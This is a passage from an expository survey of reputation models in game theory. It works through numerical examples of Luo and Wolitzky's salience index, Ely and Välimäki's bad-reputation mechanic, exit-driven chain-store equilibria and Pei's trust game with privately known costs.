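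Supermodular payoffs help in Pei's model too, but they do not guarantee the full payoff by themselves. In one example, effort costs a high-quality firm 1 and a low-quality firm 4/3. If customers initially think high quality is more likely than not, a patient firm can secure a payoff of 1 with high quality and 2/3 with low quality by always working hard. If they think low quality is more likely, both kinds of firm earn less. Luo and Wolitzky need no such condition on customers' beliefs about the state, because the catch changes every day and nobody has to learn about it.

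Between these extremes, the state may change but tend to persist. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain 2026) analyses a sender who privately observes a changing state and sends messages to a receiver. The receiver cannot detect deviations that preserve the message frequencies if the states are independent over time, but some of these deviations become detectable if the states are correlated. Similarly, if the chef's good catches came in runs, a chef who worked hard only on good days would have runs of high effort, while one who chose days at random would not. Independent states therefore make it especially hard to identify a strategy from the record.

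Luo and Wolitzky's test requires the Stackelberg strategy to be strictly better than its confounds, so the strategy can't pass when messages have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Suppose that a prosecutor wants convictions and that judges see her past recommendations but never learn who was guilty. If lying doesn't lower her payoff, it depends only on how many defendants she recommends for conviction, not on which ones. The tie breaks if recommending that an innocent defendant be convicted lowers her payoff slightly. Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient prosecutor can then secure nearly her commitment payoff if the prior includes the corresponding commitment type.

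### Three rounds of reasoning

Watson's argument for the quality firm took two rounds of deleting strategies, but Luo and Wolitzky's takes three. The first deletes any strategy of the defender that she could improve on without changing the distribution of her actions. When x + y is below 1, this removes fighting at random. The second deletes any behaviour by opponents that is not a best response to one of the defender's remaining strategies, given the prior. The third deletes any strategy of the defender that is not a best response to opponents' remaining behaviour.

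The additional round requires more of the opponents. A customer of the quality firm could believe anything about the rational firm's motives, because repeated high effort would eventually correct her forecasts. In the deterrence game, an opponent may forecast the fights perfectly and still defect if he thinks a rational defender fights at random. To be deterred, he must know enough about the defender's payoffs to see that fighting at random would be a mistake for her.

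The opponent does not need to know the defender's payoffs exactly. Luo and Wolitzky note that their results extend to several rational types with different preferences, provided that all have the same Stackelberg strategy and it is confound-defeating for each. For example, if y is 0.5, the opponent could be unsure whether x is 0.1 or 0.4. But if he thinks x might be 0.7, the theorem no longer applies, because a rational defender with that payoff would rather fight after signals of cooperation. They leave open what a patient defender can secure when the Stackelberg strategy is confound-defeating for only some of the rational types.

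## Deterrence with a rival commitment type: the salience index

When x + y is below 1, opponents can rule out random fighting by a rational defender but not by a commitment type, because a commitment type doesn't respond to payoffs.

Suppose the prior includes both the Stackelberg type, which accommodates after signal c and fights after signal d, and a rival type, which ignores its signals and accommodates with probability p in every period. The rival might be a country whose wars depend on its domestic politics, not on what its neighbours do. Take p = 0.9 as before, but let g = l = 0.5 and x = y = 0.3. The Stackelberg strategy still earns 0.9 against cooperators, and the minmax payoff is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

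When opponents cooperate, both types fight in 10 percent of periods, so the ratio between the two types' probabilities stays at its prior value. If the Stackelberg type is the only commitment type, a patient defender is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 0.9. Luo and Wolitzky extend that result to priors that include rival commitment types, where the guarantee depends on how salient the Stackelberg type is.

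### Which types count as rivals

Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy behaviourally confounded if another commitment type in the prior would produce the same distribution of actions against some opponent behaviour that is a best response to some strategy of the defender. Opponents need not behave this way in equilibrium.

This definition covers many types in the deterrence game. The Stackelberg type fights 10 percent of the time if everyone cooperates, 90 percent if everyone defects, and at some rate in between if opponents mix. Any type that fights at a fixed rate from 10 to 90 percent therefore matches it for some mix of cooperation and defection. For example, a type that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fight matches it when half of the opponents cooperate.

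A type is harmless if it fights more often than the Stackelberg type against both cooperators and defectors, or less often against both. For example, a type that never fights after c and fights after half of all d signals is harmless, since it fights 5 percent of the time against cooperators and 45 percent against defectors. Types that always fight or never fight are also harmless.

Confounding is much rarer in the chef's game, where nature decides whether the catch is good. A chef who works hard only on good days works hard on exactly half of all days, so only rivals who also work hard on exactly half of all days cause confounding. A rival who works hard on a random 49 percent of days leaves a slightly different record, and customers will eventually notice. Luo and Wolitzky therefore consider it fairly harmless to assume away behavioural confounding in games like the chef's, but much more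 restrictive in games like deterrence, where the opponents' own behaviour affects the record.

A mix of types may also match the Stackelberg type even when none of them does so alone. If opponents assign probability 0.9 to a type that always accommodates and 0.1 to a type that always fights, they expect a fight today with probability 0.1, just as they would from the Stackelberg type facing cooperators. This does no lasting harm, because opponents can rule out both types once they have seen one fight and one period without a fight.

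### The critical share

Let c be the share that opponents currently give to the Stackelberg type, out of the total probability of the two commitment types. Leave the rational type aside for now. An opponent who cooperates faces a fight with probability 0.1 from either type, so he expects

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85.

An opponent who defects earns 1.5 if the defender accommodates and nothing if she fights. The Stackelberg type fights him with probability 0.9 and the rival with probability 0.1, so he expects

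1.5 × (0.9 − 0.8c) = 1.35 − 1.2c.

He cooperates if c is above 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417. With general payoffs, cooperating is worth p − (1 − p)l and defecting is worth (1 + g)(p − (2p − 1)c). Setting them equal gives the critical share

c₀ = (pg + (1 − p)l) / ((2p − 1)(1 + g)).

Here g is what the opponent gains by defecting when the defender accommodates, and l is what he loses by cooperating when she fights. The critical share rises as detection gets worse. With p = 0.8 it would be 0.556. With p = 2/3 it would be 1, and no share would be enough, because even a defender known to play the Stackelberg strategy would leave opponents indifferent.

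When there are more than two commitment types, Luo and Wolitzky define c₀ by a worst case. They consider every belief over the confounding types under which opponents have a best response that is not a best response to the Stackelberg strategy. The critical share is the highest share of the Stackelberg type in any such belief, up to a technical limit. If no such belief exists, they set the salience to 1.

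### From the critical share to the index

Let m be the Stackelberg type's share of the prior weight on the confounding commitment types, itself included. The share opponents assign to it may change as they learn, but Bayesian beliefs average to the prior, so the average share across all possible records, weighted by their probabilities, is m.

Suppose the share ends up above c₀ with probability q. In that case it is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most c₀. The average therefore satisfies

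m ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × c₀,

which rearranges to q ≥ (m − c₀)/(1 − c₀). The salience of the Stackelberg type is this lower limit, or zero if the limit is negative:

β = max{(m − c₀)/(1 − c₀), 0}.

With m = 0.7, in the worst case, the share rises to 1 with probability 0.486 and falls to 0.417 with probability 0.514. These outcomes average to 0.7.

The average uses the beliefs of opponents who do not know which commitment type they face, whereas the theorem needs the corresponding probability for a defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy in every period. The expected share for her is at least m, because evidence tends to favour the truth. The inequality therefore still holds, and β is still a valid lower limit.

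### Theorem 2

Luo and Wolitzky's Theorem 2 turns this probability into a payoff. Suppose the prior includes a type that always plays some strategy s*, and that s* is confound-defeating with salience β. Then, as δ approaches 1, the long-run player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least

β × V(s*) + (1 − β) × V₀(s*)

in the limit. V(s*) is the commitment payoff of s*, and V₀(s*) is what s* earns against the worst 0-confirmed best response. In the deterrence game, these are p and 1 − p.

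If the defender plays s* in every period, opponents' beliefs settle on types that predict the same actions, as in Theorem 1. When the Stackelberg type's share is then above c₀, opponents would cooperate if they knew the defender was a commitment type. They would also cooperate if they knew she was rational, because a rational defender whose actions fit the record must be playing something close to s*. They therefore cooperate without knowing which she is, so the rational type does not appear in m or c₀, even if it has 99 percent of the prior. If the share is at or below c₀, the theorem allows for the worst 0-confirmed response in every later period.

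In the example, the bound is 0.1 + 0.8β:

| Prior share of the Stackelberg type, m | Salience, β | Guaranteed payoff in the patient limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |

A defender can always get 0.37 by accommodating in every period, so the last row is uninformative. The bound passes 0.37 only when m is above about 0.61. For shares between 0.417 and 0.61, the salience is positive but the theorem still adds no information. This is partly because the proof has the defender keep fighting after every d signal even if she can no longer deter anyone, which earns her 0.1, less than she would get by accommodating.

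The guarantee rises linearly from 0.1 at the critical share to 0.9 at a share of 1. Luo and Wolitzky contrast this with earlier work on bad reputation, where the Stackelberg type had to be overwhelmingly more likely than its rivals.

### Why absolute weight drops out

Suppose the prior gives 0.7 percent to the Stackelberg type, 0.3 percent to the rival and 99 percent to the rational type. If we divide both commitment types' probabilities by a thousand and give the difference to the rational type, m is still 0.7 and β is still 0.49, so the limiting guarantee does not change.

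If we instead leave the Stackelberg type at 0.7 percent and raise the rival type to 3 percent, m falls to 0.19 and β to zero. When the quality firm's effort was visible, a hard-working firm lost only one more customer if the rival type was a hundred times as likely as the Stackelberg type. Deb and Ishii note that even the upper bounds on payoffs in earlier reputation models generally did not depend on the relative probabilities of commitment types.

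Absolute weight still determines how patient the defender must be. In Gossner's argument, the total forecasting error is at most −log μ, where μ is the absolute weight of the Stackelberg type. Dividing μ by a thousand, starting from 0.7 percent, raises this limit from 5.0 to 11.9, so opponents can keep making mistakes for more than twice as long. As with the quality firm, the guarantee disappears if μ shrinks while δ stays fixed.

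### How tight the bound is

Luo and Wolitzky prove a lower bound on the defender's payoff, but they do not show that any equilibrium attains it. In their own example, a more careful analysis of what opponents learn gives a much higher bound.

The rival in that example behaves like the Stackelberg type only while opponents cooperate. If an opponent defects, the Stackelberg type fights with probability 0.9 and the rival with probability 0.1. Fighting a defector therefore multiplies the odds of the Stackelberg type relative to the rival by nine, and accommodating one divides them by nine.

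Suppose m = 0.4, where the theorem guarantees only 0.10, and opponents have already ruled out the rational type. The odds of the Stackelberg type against the rival type are 2 to 3, slightly below the critical 5 to 7, so the first opponent defects. If the defender plays the Stackelberg strategy, she fights him with probability 0.9. One fight raises the odds to 6 to 1, a share of 0.86. Opponents then cooperate, and the share stays at 0.86 because they learn nothing more about which type they face. Including the cases where she does not fight the first opponent, there are 1.25 defections on average before opponents cooperate.

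Bringing back the rational type delays the process but does not stop it. Whenever an opponent defects against a defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy, at least one of two things must be true:

- The rival still has a noticeable share. The defection then produces evidence against it, and the total amount of such evidence is limited by −log m.
- The rival's share is negligible. The situation is then almost the same as with a single commitment type, where opponents defect only if their forecast of the defender's actions is clearly wrong. The total error of those forecasts is limited by −log μ.

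The expected number of defections is therefore bounded by a number that does not depend on δ. (If opponents mix between cooperating and defecting, the number of periods in which they do so may have no such bound, but the average loss still vanishes as δ approaches 1.) A very patient defender is guaranteed nearly 0.9 for any positive m. This rival meets the definition of confounding because the records match under some behaviour, but they stop matching exactly when opponents stop cooperating.

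A rival type is much more dangerous if it behaves like the Stackelberg type when opponents defect. Luo and Wolitzky mention in a footnote that a type that fights with probability p after every signal would overturn the guarantee they derived with a single commitment type. In the example, this rival fights 90 percent of the time, as the Stackelberg type does against defectors. Because g equals l, the critical share is again 0.417. If m is below that, there is an equilibrium in which every opponent defects and the rational defender always accommodates, however patient she is. She earns 0.37. If she instead fought after every d signal, opponents would eventually rule out the rational type but never learn which commitment type they faced. Cooperating for a few periods would reveal the type, but each opponent plays only once and has no reason to sacrifice payoff for information that only later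 opponents could use.

When the share is above the critical level, the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose opponents have ruled out the rational type, m is 0.7 and the defender plays the Stackelberg strategy. The first opponent cooperates. If the signal is wrong, the defender fights him, which is nine times as likely under the rival's strategy. The share then falls from 0.7 to 0.21, so every later opponent defects and the share never moves again. If the signal is right, the defender accommodates and the odds move in her favour by a factor of nine. The chance that wrong signals ever push the share below the critical level is exactly one in nine. With m = 0.9, the defender can survive one early wrong signal, and the chance is one in 81.

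| Prior share, m | Chance of failure allowed by the theorem, 1 − β | Chance of failure against this rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The theorem allows for more bad luck partly because it covers any pattern of learning. But it is too cautious even in the worst case described earlier, in which the share goes from 0.7 to either 1 or 0.417. The share can reach 1 only on a record that the rival could not have produced, so the whole 0.486 probability of reaching 1 comes from the Stackelberg type, which has a weight of 0.7. A defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy therefore succeeds with probability 0.486/0.7, or 0.69. The same calculation with odds instead of shares works in general and replaces β with β/m. In the example, the bound at m = 0.7 rises from 0.49 to 0.66, and the theorem becomes informative at a share of 0.52 instead of 0.61.

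In the chef's game, the rival who works hard on a random half of days matches the Stackelberg type whatever customers do, so the share of the Stackelberg type never changes. Trust is worth 0.5 to a customer facing the Stackelberg type and −0.25 to one facing the rival, so the critical share is one third. Suppose w and z are positive, so that the Stackelberg strategy is confound-defeating. Then a patient chef is guaranteed nearly 1.5 if m is above one third. If m is below one third, there is an equilibrium in which the rational chef never works hard, nobody trusts the restaurant and the chef earns 0. The bound in Theorem 2 is a sloping line instead of a jump, and at m = 0.5 it guarantees the chef only 0.

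The salience formula is the same in these cases, but the outcomes differ greatly. For a very patient player, relative weight does not matter if the rival matches only under the response she wants, but it determines the outcome if the rival matches under every response. If the rival matches only under the response she fears, relative weight determines whether she can be trapped from the start and, above the critical share, how much bad luck she can have before she is trapped. Deb and Ishii's mirror-image types resemble the chef's rival, because no signal can change their probability relative to the good types they copy.

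### Rivals with negligible probability

The definition of c₀ takes the worst case over all beliefs about the confounding types, including beliefs that the prior makes extremely unlikely. Adding a type with almost no probability can therefore change the index a great deal.

A perverse type that fights after c and accommodates after d counts as confounding because it matches the Stackelberg type when half of the opponents cooperate. In the example, an opponent cooperates only if a fight is more than 41.7 percentage points more likely after d than after c. If the opponent assigns probability p to the Stackelberg type and 1 − p to the perverse type, this difference is 2p − 1, so p must be above 0.708. The perverse type therefore raises the critical share from 0.417 to 0.708, even if its prior probability is one in a billion.

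Adding a rival type with a prior probability of one in a billion lowers the salience from 0.49 to zero at m = 0.7, and from 0.83 to 0.66 at m = 0.9. Opponents' behaviour should hardly change, since a type that starts out so unlikely will rarely become likely enough to matter. The drop comes from the way the bound is calculated. Anyone who applies the index to a real case should therefore check whether the result depends on a rival type that everyone considers very unlikely.

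### Where the shares come from

The relative weight on two types has lasting effects only because both types make the record exactly equally likely, and small mistakes can break this tie. Vong argues that reputation effects need two kinds of credibility: observers must give a commitment type positive probability, and that type must explain the signals well enough under their model of the world.

Suppose the chef's customers believe that 45 percent of catches are good, when the true figure is 50 percent. They then expect the Stackelberg type to work hard on 45 percent of days and the random rival to do so on 50 percent. A chef who works hard on exactly the good days produces a record that fits the rival better. If customers have ruled out the rational type and start with m = 0.9, m falls below their critical level, now 0.48, after about 450 days if evidence accumulates at its average rate.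 A higher starting share would only delay this. The chef could restore the fit by skipping one good day in ten, but she would have to know what her customers believed.

Even when observers have the right model, the theorem takes m as given. Luo and Wolitzky explain that in the deterrence game, the condition requires opponents to think that an irrational defender is much more likely to fight only when she detects an attack than to fight at random. This seems reasonable if "hit back when attacked" is the first rule that comes to mind. But it is also not hard to imagine a government that starts wars for domestic reasons, and every such type with a fixed rate of fighting between 10 and 90 percent lowers the Stackelberg type's share. If the Stackelberg type has a prior of 1 percent and ten rivals have 0.5 percent each, it is the most likely commitment type but has only one sixth of their combined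 prior.

If two types produce the same record, a historian who has only the list of wars cannot tell them apart any better than the opponents could. Evidence about the signals would help. Luo and Wolitzky note that if opponents could see past signals as well as past actions, standard results would guarantee a patient defender her Stackelberg payoff. If an archival document shows that the defender detected an attack, rightly or wrongly, and fought, it multiplies the odds in favor of the Stackelberg type by ten, because that type always fights after such a signal and the 10 percent rival does so one time in ten. Starting from m = 0.4, this raises the share to 0.87.

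## The car mechanic: a salient bad type drives customers away

In the deterrence game, rival commitment types did harm by leaving the same record as the Stackelberg type. A type with a very different record can do even more harm if the rational player goes too far to avoid looking like it. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a case where this effort destroys all gains from trade.

### The mechanic and her customers

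A mechanic meets a new customer in every period. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability. If the customer hires her, she privately learns which it needs and then chooses a repair. The right repair gives the customer 1 and the wrong one gives him −3. If he stays away, both get 0. The rational mechanic has the same payoffs as her customer, so they have no conflict of interest.

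Later customers see whether earlier ones hired her and which repairs she made, but not what the cars needed.

| Mechanic's strategy | Share of cars that get a new engine | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: the repair the car needs | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always a new engine | 1 | −1 |
| Always a tune-up | 0 | −1 |

If everyone knows the mechanic is rational, there is an equilibrium in which she is always honest, customers always hire her and both sides earn 1, whatever her discount factor. Honesty is also her Stackelberg strategy.

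Suppose the prior gives probability 0.01 to a bad type, a commitment type that replaces the engine in every car. Customers who expect the rational mechanic to be honest will hire her until the probability of the bad type exceeds one half. The odds that she is the bad type start at 1 to 99, and each engine replacement doubles them, because the bad type is twice as likely as an honest mechanic to replace an engine. Six replacements in a row raise the odds to 64 to 99, and a seventh raises them to 128 to 99, a probability of 56 percent. A single tune-up would prove that she is not the bad type, because the bad type never gives one.

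An honest mechanic would therefore lose her customers only if the first seven cars all needed engines, which has a probability of 1 in 128. But if the first six did, a patient mechanic would not accept the risk of losing her customers when the seventh car arrived.

### How honesty unravels

Suppose the first six cars needed engines and the seventh does too. If the mechanic replaces the engine, she earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, for an average payoff of 1 − δ. If she gives a tune-up instead, she loses 3 today but proves that she is not the bad type. If customers then trust her forever, her average payoff is −3(1 − δ) + δ. The tune-up is better for her when δ is above 4/5.

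The seventh customer foresees this, so he expects a tune-up from the rational mechanic and a new engine from the bad type, whatever his car needs. Either is worth −1 to him, so he stays away regardless of what he believes about her type. Six engine replacements are therefore enough to end the mechanic's business, and she faces the same temptation after five. The sixth customer foresees this and stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so even the first does not hire her.

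Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, proves that when δ is above this cutoff, nobody ever hires the mechanic in any Nash equilibrium where customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that restriction, some customers may hire her, but Ely and Välimäki prove that her payoff still tends to 0 as δ approaches 1.

The reason is that customers can trust her only if a needless tune-up brings little reward. Let v_e and v_t be her average payoffs from the next period on, after an engine replacement and after a tune-up. She is willing to replace an engine that needs replacing only if

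(1 − δ) + δv_e ≥ −3(1 − δ) + δv_t.

At the last replacement that customers will tolerate, v_e is 0, so with δ = 0.99, v_t can be at most about 0.04. Customers must almost always avoid a mechanic they know to be rational, which makes these equilibria hard to believe.

The same inequality limits her payoff in the whole game. An honest mechanic earns (1 − δ) + δ(v_e + v_t)/2, which by the inequality is at most

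3(1 − δ) + δv_e.

Customers hire the mechanic only if they think honest repair is at least 50 percent likely. They then expect an engine replacement with probability at most 3/4, so each replacement multiplies their belief that she is the bad type by at least 4/3. Starting from 0.01, that belief passes one half after at most 14 replacements, and customers then stop hiring her. Each replacement adds at most 3(1 − δ) to the upper bound on her payoff, and periods without a customer add nothing. Her payoff in any Nash equilibrium is therefore at most 42(1 − δ), which is 0.42 when δ is 0.99 and 0.042 when δ is 0.999.

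Patience helped the quality firm, but it ruins the mechanic. With δ = 0.8, there is an equilibrium in which customers hire her until she has replaced seven engines in a row, and she earns 0.998. This equilibrium exists because she is just impatient enough to stay honest even when, after six replacements in a row, the seventh car also needs a new engine.

### Which games have this problem

In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) prove a general theorem for what they call bad reputation games. In these games, the short-run players can decline to participate, and later players then learn nothing about what the long-run player would have done. Short-run players participate only if the long-run player takes at least one of a set of "friendly" actions with some minimum probability. For the mechanic, the friendly action is honest repair.

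The game must also have bad signals, which are most likely after certain unfriendly actions but can follow friendly ones too. An engine replacement is a bad signal because the bad type always replaces the engine, while an honest mechanic does so half the time. Every friendly action that the long-run player could be willing to take must also have a temptation, which is another action that makes all the bad signals less likely and all the other signals more likely. The mechanic's temptation is to give every car a tune-up, which, despite the name, lowers her current payoff.

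If the friendly commitment types are unlikely enough, the long-run player's highest Nash equilibrium payoff approaches what she gets when nobody participates. The theorem also assumes that her opponents cannot punish her more harshly than by leaving. Otherwise they could threaten to do so if she gave in to the temptation. Ely and colleagues show that the theorem holds without this assumption in games with only two signals after participation, such as the mechanic's.

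In another of their examples, a teacher has no private information about what students need. Students take a class only if they expect good teaching. A good teacher who collects evaluations honestly usually gets good ones, but a bad type teaches poorly and manipulates the evaluations so that they are always good. A long run of excellent evaluations therefore makes students suspicious, and a patient good teacher would be tempted to teach badly to get a poor evaluation. If students expect this, they do not take the class.

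### Adding an honest commitment type

So far, the bad type has been the only commitment type. Ely and colleagues also allow a Stackelberg type, which is always honest. Let s be the prior probability of the Stackelberg type and b that of the bad type. With the payoffs above, the priors fall into three regions.

If b is above one half, customers never hire the mechanic, because the risk of a bad type is too high even if the rational type is honest. If s is above one half, they hire her whatever they expect from the rational type, and there is an equilibrium in which a patient mechanic earns nearly 1. She can prove that she is not bad by giving the first car a tune-up regardless of what it needs, at an average payoff of −1, and customers then trust her forever. This guarantees her at least −(1 − δ) + δ in that equilibrium, or 0.98 when δ is 0.99.

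When both s and b are below one half, the theorem applies if the prior satisfies the commitment-size condition. Let P(F) and P(N) be the prior probabilities of the friendly and unfriendly commitment types. The condition is

P(F) ≤ (γ/2)^(1+η) × (P(N)/P(F))^η.

Here γ is the minimum probability of a friendly action that participation requires. The exponent η is −log(γφ)/log r, where φ is the smallest amount by which the temptation lowers the probability of a bad signal, and r is the smallest factor by which a bad signal raises the odds of an unfriendly action against any other. For the mechanic, γ and φ are both one half and r is 2, so η is 2. The condition becomes

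s ≤ ¼ b^(2/3).

The table gives the largest s that satisfies it.

| Prior on the bad type, b | Largest prior on the Stackelberg type, s | Ratio of s to b | Stackelberg share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.0116 | 1.2 | 54% |
| One in ten thousand | 0.00054 | 5.4 | 84% |
| One in a million | 0.000025 | 25 | 96% |
| One in a billion | 0.00000025 | 250 | 99.6% |

In the third row, the Stackelberg type is 25 times as likely as the bad type, yet a very patient mechanic earns almost nothing in every equilibrium. The same result can hold at higher ratios, because in this game the payoff argument above works whenever s is below half the square root of b. If b is one in a million, the Stackelberg type could be almost 500 times as likely as the bad type without helping the mechanic.

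The Stackelberg type starts out 25 times as likely as the bad type, but even this lead is not enough. Suppose customers expect the rational mechanic to be honest and the first 20 cars all get new engines. Each replacement doubles the odds of the bad type against both the rational type and the Stackelberg type. The bad type began at one in a million, so after 20 replacements it is about as likely as the rational type and about 42,000 times as likely as the Stackelberg type. The odds between the Stackelberg and rational types have not changed, because both replace engines at the same rate.

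The customer at that point cares mainly about what the rational mechanic will do, who is tempted to give a needless tune-up. As Wolitzky explains, the mechanic still wants to separate herself from the bad type even when she could look like the Stackelberg type. The Stackelberg type helps only if its absolute weight is large enough to affect customers' decisions directly.

If we fix the ratio of s to b at any level and make both types rarer, the condition eventually holds. Ely and colleagues therefore say it holds for almost all small enough departures from certainty that the mechanic is rational.

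### Why relative weight is enough for the defender

Luo and Wolitzky's salience index depends only on relative weights. In the deterrence game, where the critical share is 0.417, a Stackelberg share of 96 percent guarantees a patient defender about 0.85, however small both priors are. But a mechanic with the same share earns almost nothing once the two types are rare enough.

Luo and Wolitzky attribute the difference to what observers see when short-run players respond badly. If opponents defect, the defender still fights or accommodates, and everyone sees which. If customers stay away from the mechanic, there are no repairs to see, so her reputation doesn't change, however patient she is.

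They make this point with a game in which a short-run player chooses whether to delegate a decision, but delegates with a small probability even when he prefers not to. In the mechanic's case, suppose that one in 20 customers who would rather stay away has to hire her, perhaps because his car has broken down outside her garage. Later customers see these repairs too.

Honest repair is then confound-defeating, because if the mechanic swaps the repairs on two cars that need different ones, her record stays the same but her combined payoff falls from 2 to −6. The bad type leaves a different record from the honest type, so it is not a confounding rival and the salience of the Stackelberg type is 1. Luo and Wolitzky's theorem guarantees a patient mechanic a payoff of nearly 1 for any positive s, even if the bad type is much more likely.

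We can calculate how long this takes when s is 0.001. A mechanic who is always honest gives a tune-up to half the customers who have to hire her. On average, at most 40 customers refuse her before a tune-up rules out the bad type. After that, a customer refuses only if he expects too many needless repairs. To expect that, he must put the probability of an engine replacement at 1/4 or less, or at 3/4 or more, when it is actually 1/2. Gossner's entropy argument limits the expected number of these refusals to about 960, given that later customers see the repair only one time in 20. The expected total is therefore at most about 1,000 refusals, each of which lowers her payoff by 0.95 on average. Honesty thus earns her at least 0.90 when δ is 0.9999.

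If only one reluctant customer in a thousand had to hire her, the limit on refusals would be 50 times as large. If no reluctant customer has to hire her, there is no limit, and the 1992 bound guarantees her only 0, as in the purchase game. Some equilibrium of that game gave the firm 0, but every equilibrium gives the mechanic close to 0 if she is patient and the commitment-size condition holds.

### What would bring customers back

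If later customers could see what each car had needed, a new engine in a car that needed one would not be evidence against the mechanic, because the bad type and the honest type are equally likely to install one in that case. More generally, Ely and colleagues prove that a game is never a bad reputation game if later players see exactly what the long-run player did whenever somebody participated.

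Ely and colleagues let customers see whether each repaired car worked, but assume that even an honest mechanic sometimes misdiagnoses a car. However rare these mistakes are, her payoff still tends to 0 as δ approaches 1. But if her diagnoses are right 99 percent of the time, a successful engine replacement multiplies the odds of the bad type by only about 1.01, so it would take more than 450 in a row to raise the odds as much as seven replacements did before. A failed replacement multiplies the odds by 100. With accurate diagnoses, the proof needs a far more patient mechanic, so the result has little bearing on a moderately patient one whose customers report whether their cars run.

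Ely and colleagues also let the mechanic add a gift of money to a repair, and later customers can see the gift. If it is large enough to make up for a needless tune-up, there is an equilibrium in which she gives it in the first period, everyone learns that she is rational, and customers hire her from then on. They write that a smaller gift makes no difference, but this seems to require a second bad type that also gives gifts. If the only bad type never gives anything, a small gift with an honest repair is enough to show that the mechanic is rational.

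Limiting customers' memory helps less. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, Sperisen (2018) lets customers see only recent periods. If they see many periods, the bad reputation effect remains, because a spell without customers leads to more such spells. If they see only a few, the effect disappears, but only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions. Sperisen finds no intermediate length of memory that lets customers learn something valuable without giving the mechanic a reason to make needless repairs.

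Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss if all of them have long-run objectives. A customer who expects to return has a reason to try a doubtful mechanic, because he can use what he learns about her later, whereas what a one-time customer learns would help only others. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a recommender who may lack expertise and, if so, cannot imitate one who has it. The uninformed recommender's concern for reputation can shut down the market even when the consumer is long-lived.

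### When the relationship can end for good

The mechanic's business could resume if customers changed their minds. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, the game itself can end, and business could not resume after that.

The paper considers a chain-store game with no fixed last period, in which entrants can see all of the incumbent's past actions. An entrant gets 1 if the incumbent shares the market, −1 if it fights and 0 if he stays out. In each period it survives, the incumbent gets 1 from sharing, 0 from fighting and 2 if nobody enters. It does not discount, so its payoff is the expected total over the periods it survives. Suppose it survives a period with probability 0.99 if the entrant stays out, 0.02 if it shares and 0.01 if it fights. If every entrant stays out, its expected total is 198.

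Even if the prior gives a small probability to a tough type that always fights, there is an equilibrium in which the first entrant comes in and the rational incumbent shares. If the incumbent survives, later entrants stay out because they expect it to fight, and it would fight because sharing again would bring entry forever. Sharing in the first period is worth 0.02 × (1 + 198), or about 4. Fighting would convince everyone that the incumbent was tough, but it is worth only 0.01 × 198, or about 2. The rational incumbent therefore shares and earns about 4 instead of 198. The paper proves that with suitable survival probabilities, the Stackelberg payoff can be as large as we like while some equilibrium gives the long-run player almost nothing.

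This cannot happen in a Markov equilibrium, where players behave the same way whenever beliefs about the long-run player's type are the same. Once entrants know the incumbent is rational, they therefore always enter, whatever the history. Sharing in the first period is worth only about 0.02, so the rational incumbent would rather fight. The paper shows that under an incentive condition of this kind, which the example satisfies, any positive prior on the tough type gives the incumbent its full Stackelberg payoff in every Markov equilibrium.

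The Markov restriction is strong because it rules out punishments that depend on anything except beliefs about the type. In this example, though, it removes a rather strange equilibrium, in which entrants begin to fear the incumbent just after it gives in.

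## The seller with an unknown cost: a focal type defined by its payoffs

The examples of the hard-working firm, the defender who fights only after signal d and the honest mechanic all used commitment types that followed a strategy whatever the payoffs. Sellers with good reputations are rarely like that. A careful builder may do good work at a lower cost than her rivals and still save money by cutting corners. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) replaces the commitment type with a seller of this kind. Every type maximises her own payoff and gains by betraying a buyer's trust, and the types differ only in how much they gain.

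### The trust game

In each period a new buyer decides whether to trust the seller. If he does, she chooses high or low effort.

| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not trust | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer trusts, high effort | 1 − θ | b |
| Buyer trusts, low effort | 1 | −c |

The seller's cost of high effort, θ, lies between 0 and 1 and never changes. Only the seller knows it, but buyers see all past outcomes. A buyer trusts her if he thinks the probability of high effort is at least γ = c/(b + c). Take b = c = 1, so γ = 1/2, and suppose θ is either 0.2 or 0.6.

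A seller who could commit to a mixture would choose high effort with probability γ, just enough to win the buyer's trust, and earn 1 − γθ. This Stackelberg payoff is 0.9 for the low-cost seller and 0.7 for the high-cost seller. If buyers know her cost, she can earn at most her payoff from high effort, as was true of the quality firm. This payoff is 1 − θ, or 0.8 for the low-cost seller and 0.4 for the high-cost seller.

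Uncertainty about the cost does not raise the low-cost seller's limit of 0.8. If she is willing to work hard whenever a buyer trusts her, then always doing so is one of her best strategies, and it earns at most 0.8. The alternative is that at some point a buyer trusts the seller only because he expects effort from the high-cost type, while the low-cost type shirks for certain. A high-cost seller who works hard at that point reveals her cost and earns at most 0.4 from then on. Copying the low-cost seller must not earn her more than that. Let h and l be the discounted shares of the remaining periods in which buyers trust the low-cost seller and she works hard or shirks. Then 0.4h + l is at most 0.4, so the low-cost seller earns

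0.8h + l ≤ 0.4 + 0.4h ≤ 0.8.

Pei proves by induction that the limit holds for any number of types. The result does not apply to a commitment type, because such a type has no payoff to protect.

### The highest payoff for each type

The high-cost seller can do better than 0.4, but two constraints limit her. Let h and l now be the shares of periods in which buyers trust her and she works hard or shirks. Buyers predict her effort well in all but a bounded number of periods, so if she is very patient, h must be at least about as large as l. The low-cost seller could also copy her, and must not earn more than 0.8 by doing so:

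0.8h + l ≤ 0.8.

The high-cost seller's payoff, 0.4h + l, is highest when both constraints bind. Then h and l are both 4/9, buyers refuse to trust her in the remaining ninth of the periods, and she earns 0.62.

In general, the highest equilibrium payoff of a very patient seller with cost θ is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

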